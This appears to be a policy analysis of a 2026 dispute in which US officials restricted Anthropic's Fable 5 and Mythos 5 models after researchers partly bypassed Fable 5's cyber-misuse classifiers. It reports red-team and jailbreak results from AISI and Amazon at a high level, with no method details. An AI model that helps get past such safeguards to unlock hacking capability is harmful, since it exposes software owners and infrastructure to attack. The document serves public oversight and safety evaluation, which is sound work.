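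According to Reuters, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story about the same letter, reports that he gave no basis for needing the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a risk the law covers but offered no evidence that it had arisen. Neither account mentions a test score or a capability threshold.

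Lawyers doubted that the government had the legal authority for the restriction. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not design these powers for models that people use over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the models' weights never left the United States.

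Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, 19 days after the shutdown.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since its approved users didn't need one. Officials seem to have worried at least as much about who had access to the models as about the bypass.

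### What Anthropic had disclosed by 9 June

Anthropic had already published most of the information needed to see the danger. In the system card, it called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as building attacks, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks because its classifiers send requests about hacking to Opus 4.8.

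An official could conclude that the public was getting a dangerous model and that safety depended on its safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that releasing such a capable model "comes with risks", and it expected criminals and other adversaries to try to get around the safeguards.

Before the launch, the company, the US government, AISI and private groups together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None of them found a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

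According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, AISI tested the launch version and within a few hours got past the safeguards for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but it did not complete a long attack. AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window and warned that the time they took did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

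AISI's work makes the finding "no universal bypass found" less reassuring, because a team that gets part of the way to one in two days might get further in two months. Officials could have asked for the extra testing time before 9 June.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. It also reports that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

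Anthropic had made this argument on 12 June, both to officials and in its public statement. But it ran the detailed comparison itself, after the order, so on 12 June officials had only the word of a company that wanted to keep its product on sale.

The government may have had a little more than that. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* reproduces her account. She says the researchers also ran an Opus model, and that they used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, turning the output into working test scripts took several manual steps. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

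According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, on the grounds that other models could do the same. The letter is weaker evidence than so many signatures would normally be, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. Most signatories were probably relying on her account, on Anthropic's, or on their own experience with other models.

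In its June post, Anthropic explained that it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, to make it less likely that a harmful one got through. A bypass can therefore get a blocked request answered without exposing anything dangerous, and Anthropic said the Amazon finding was a bypass of this kind.

That seems right for what Amazon demonstrated, though it doesn't show that more work on the same method would have produced nothing more. Anthropic went too far on 12 June when it said it had received no disclosure of a worrying partial bypass that led to a harmful result. AISI's result was already public, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement unless "harmful result" means a completed attack.

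### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to "fix the jailbreak or de-deploy the model" and that he had refused, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic described the directive as a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow bypass did not justify a recall. The two sides therefore seem to agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it didn't do so until the law required it.

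The filter that ended the dispute took Anthropic more than two weeks to train and test with the government, so that Friday "fix or withdraw" effectively meant "withdraw".

The finding may have mattered less than Anthropic's reaction to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official making a similar point.

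Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's side says it cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

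Some officials also resented that Anthropic had released the model without waiting for the clearinghouse in the executive order of 2 June. But the order gave officials until early July to set up the clearinghouse, and participation was voluntary. Others suspected that the restriction was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Sacks denied this. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised the matter with the company.

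### How the three views fare

No public threshold applied to Fable 5, so people who want fixed triggers can fairly say that nobody tried one. The closest thing to a threshold came afterwards, when an administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. If officials had announced that rule in May, Fable 5 would have come under review before release on the basis of Anthropic's own scores.

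A written pass mark for safeguard tests, set by a regulator before 9 June, would also have kept customers from losing Fable 5 three days after they got it. If AISI's partial bypass had counted as a failure, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back. If it had counted as a pass, Amazon's finding would not have justified a recall because, judging by the published descriptions, it was less serious than AISI's.

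Sceptics can find much support in this case. Thousands of hours of testing had found no universal bypass, yet that result protected Anthropic for only three days. What happened next depended on phone calls and old grievances. The case also fits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that danger is not a property of the model, because removing Fable 5 prevented no harm if an attacker could get the same output from Haiku 4.5.

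But the reported capability did influence the officials, if only in the background. They singled out Anthropic's models because of what Mythos could do, and they were unlikely to have recalled a model that was no better at hacking than Opus 4.8. If the comparison is right, their mistake was to assume that bypassing a dangerous model's safeguards must unlock its dangerous capabilities. Sceptics might reply that a headline score encourages that mistake. But officials could also have made it without scores, since Anthropic had been warning about Mythos in plain words since April.

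The best account of what officials should have done on the Friday comes from people who would use evaluation results mainly to prepare and to ask questions. Officials could have asked what the bypass unlocked, whether other models could do the same, and how long a repair would take. The order also hindered preparation, because approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Alex Stamos and other security leaders complained that it had taken the best models away from them "without any real risk to justify it".

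One problem with this view is that officials did make a request, and Anthropic turned it down. Questions work better when the person asking can pause the product until they get answers.

### Which disclosure could have changed the outcome

The table lists what Anthropic or its testers disclosed before the order, plus one thing they could have disclosed. The last column gives a judgment on whether a different result would have led officials to act differently.

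| Disclosure | What the government did with it | Whether a different result would have changed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's cyber ability | Raised no objection to the release, by Anthropic's account | Probably. A much weaker model would not have alarmed officials |
| No universal bypass after thousands of hours | The same | Probably, but a universal bypass would have stopped the release, not caused a recall |
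| AISI's partial bypass | The same | Probably not, since officials left the model on sale until Amazon called |
| Whether other models can do the tasks that Fable 5 blocks | Nothing, because nobody had published it | Possibly, if testers whom officials trusted had done the comparison |

The missing comparison is the most likely candidate. Officials could have looked up Amazon's finding within an hour if they had had a list of blocked tasks showing which ones public models could already do. The Commerce Department's testing centre could have prepared that list. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers have since tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards, their view either did not reach the people who made the decision or did not persuade them.

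Even a trusted comparison might not have prevented the restriction. The NSA already wanted controls, and officials who suspected Anthropic of giving the wrong companies access might have found another reason to act.

### The best defence of the government's speed

That Friday, officials knew that Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release without safeguards, that a credible company had bypassed those safeguards within days, and that others were worried too. They could not tell in an afternoon how far the bypass went. A pause was easy to reverse, but damage to a bank or a power grid might not be. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before restricting the model. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

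Even thezvi, who ridiculed the order, thinks the White House needs the power to take such a model offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

This defence holds only while the bypass is likely enough to be serious, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that keeping Fable 5 offline costs $20 million a day, and that a serious bypass would let attackers do $400 million of damage a day. A pause is then worthwhile while the chance that the bypass is serious stays above 5%. The length of the pause doesn't change that threshold, because both amounts grow with each day. On these numbers, an official who put the chance at 10% on Friday afternoon was right to act.

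The official then learns that eight weaker models can match the bypass's output. If such a match is five times as likely for a harmless bypass as for a serious one, the official's estimate that the bypass is serious falls to about 2%, and the model should go back on sale. Anthropic had checked some other models by Friday evening, and government testers could probably have repeated the work over a weekend. So this defence justifies a pause of several days much better than one of more than two weeks.

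The form of the order is also harder to justify. It covered every foreigner, including allies and Anthropic's own foreign staff, which went far beyond the stated worry about hostile intelligence services. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which experts say no developer can provide. If any bypass justified a recall, every model capable enough to be a concern could be recalled.

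### What came out of the negotiations

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. A user who kept trying would probably still get through, although the company's monitoring should catch repeated attempts. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restricted than before the ban, in coding and on basic biology questions. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, its customers got a worse product for little gain in safety.

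Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It would tell them quickly about significant bypasses and share the fixes for independent testing. It would contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and it would help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic wants the government to put such rules into law and apply them to every developer.

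It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate bypasses. The draft has four criteria, and Amazon's finding can serve as a trial case:

| Criterion | What raises the rating | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low, if other models produce the same output |
| Breadth | One method works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
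| Ease of weaponisation | The method works at once, with little skill | Low to moderate, since it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The method is easy to find or already public | Unclear, though the researchers needed only days |

Under the capability-gain criterion, the discussion would have started with the missing comparison. But that criterion's baseline rises each time a competitor releases a stronger model, so the same bypass would then get a lower rating. A government might prefer a fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology.

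In September Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5.1, and that it had kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. The draft would commit developers to respond to the most severe bypasses as soon as they confirm them. It doesn't cover the government's response, so officials told of a critical bypass would still have to decide at the time whether to ask questions, pause the model or recall it.
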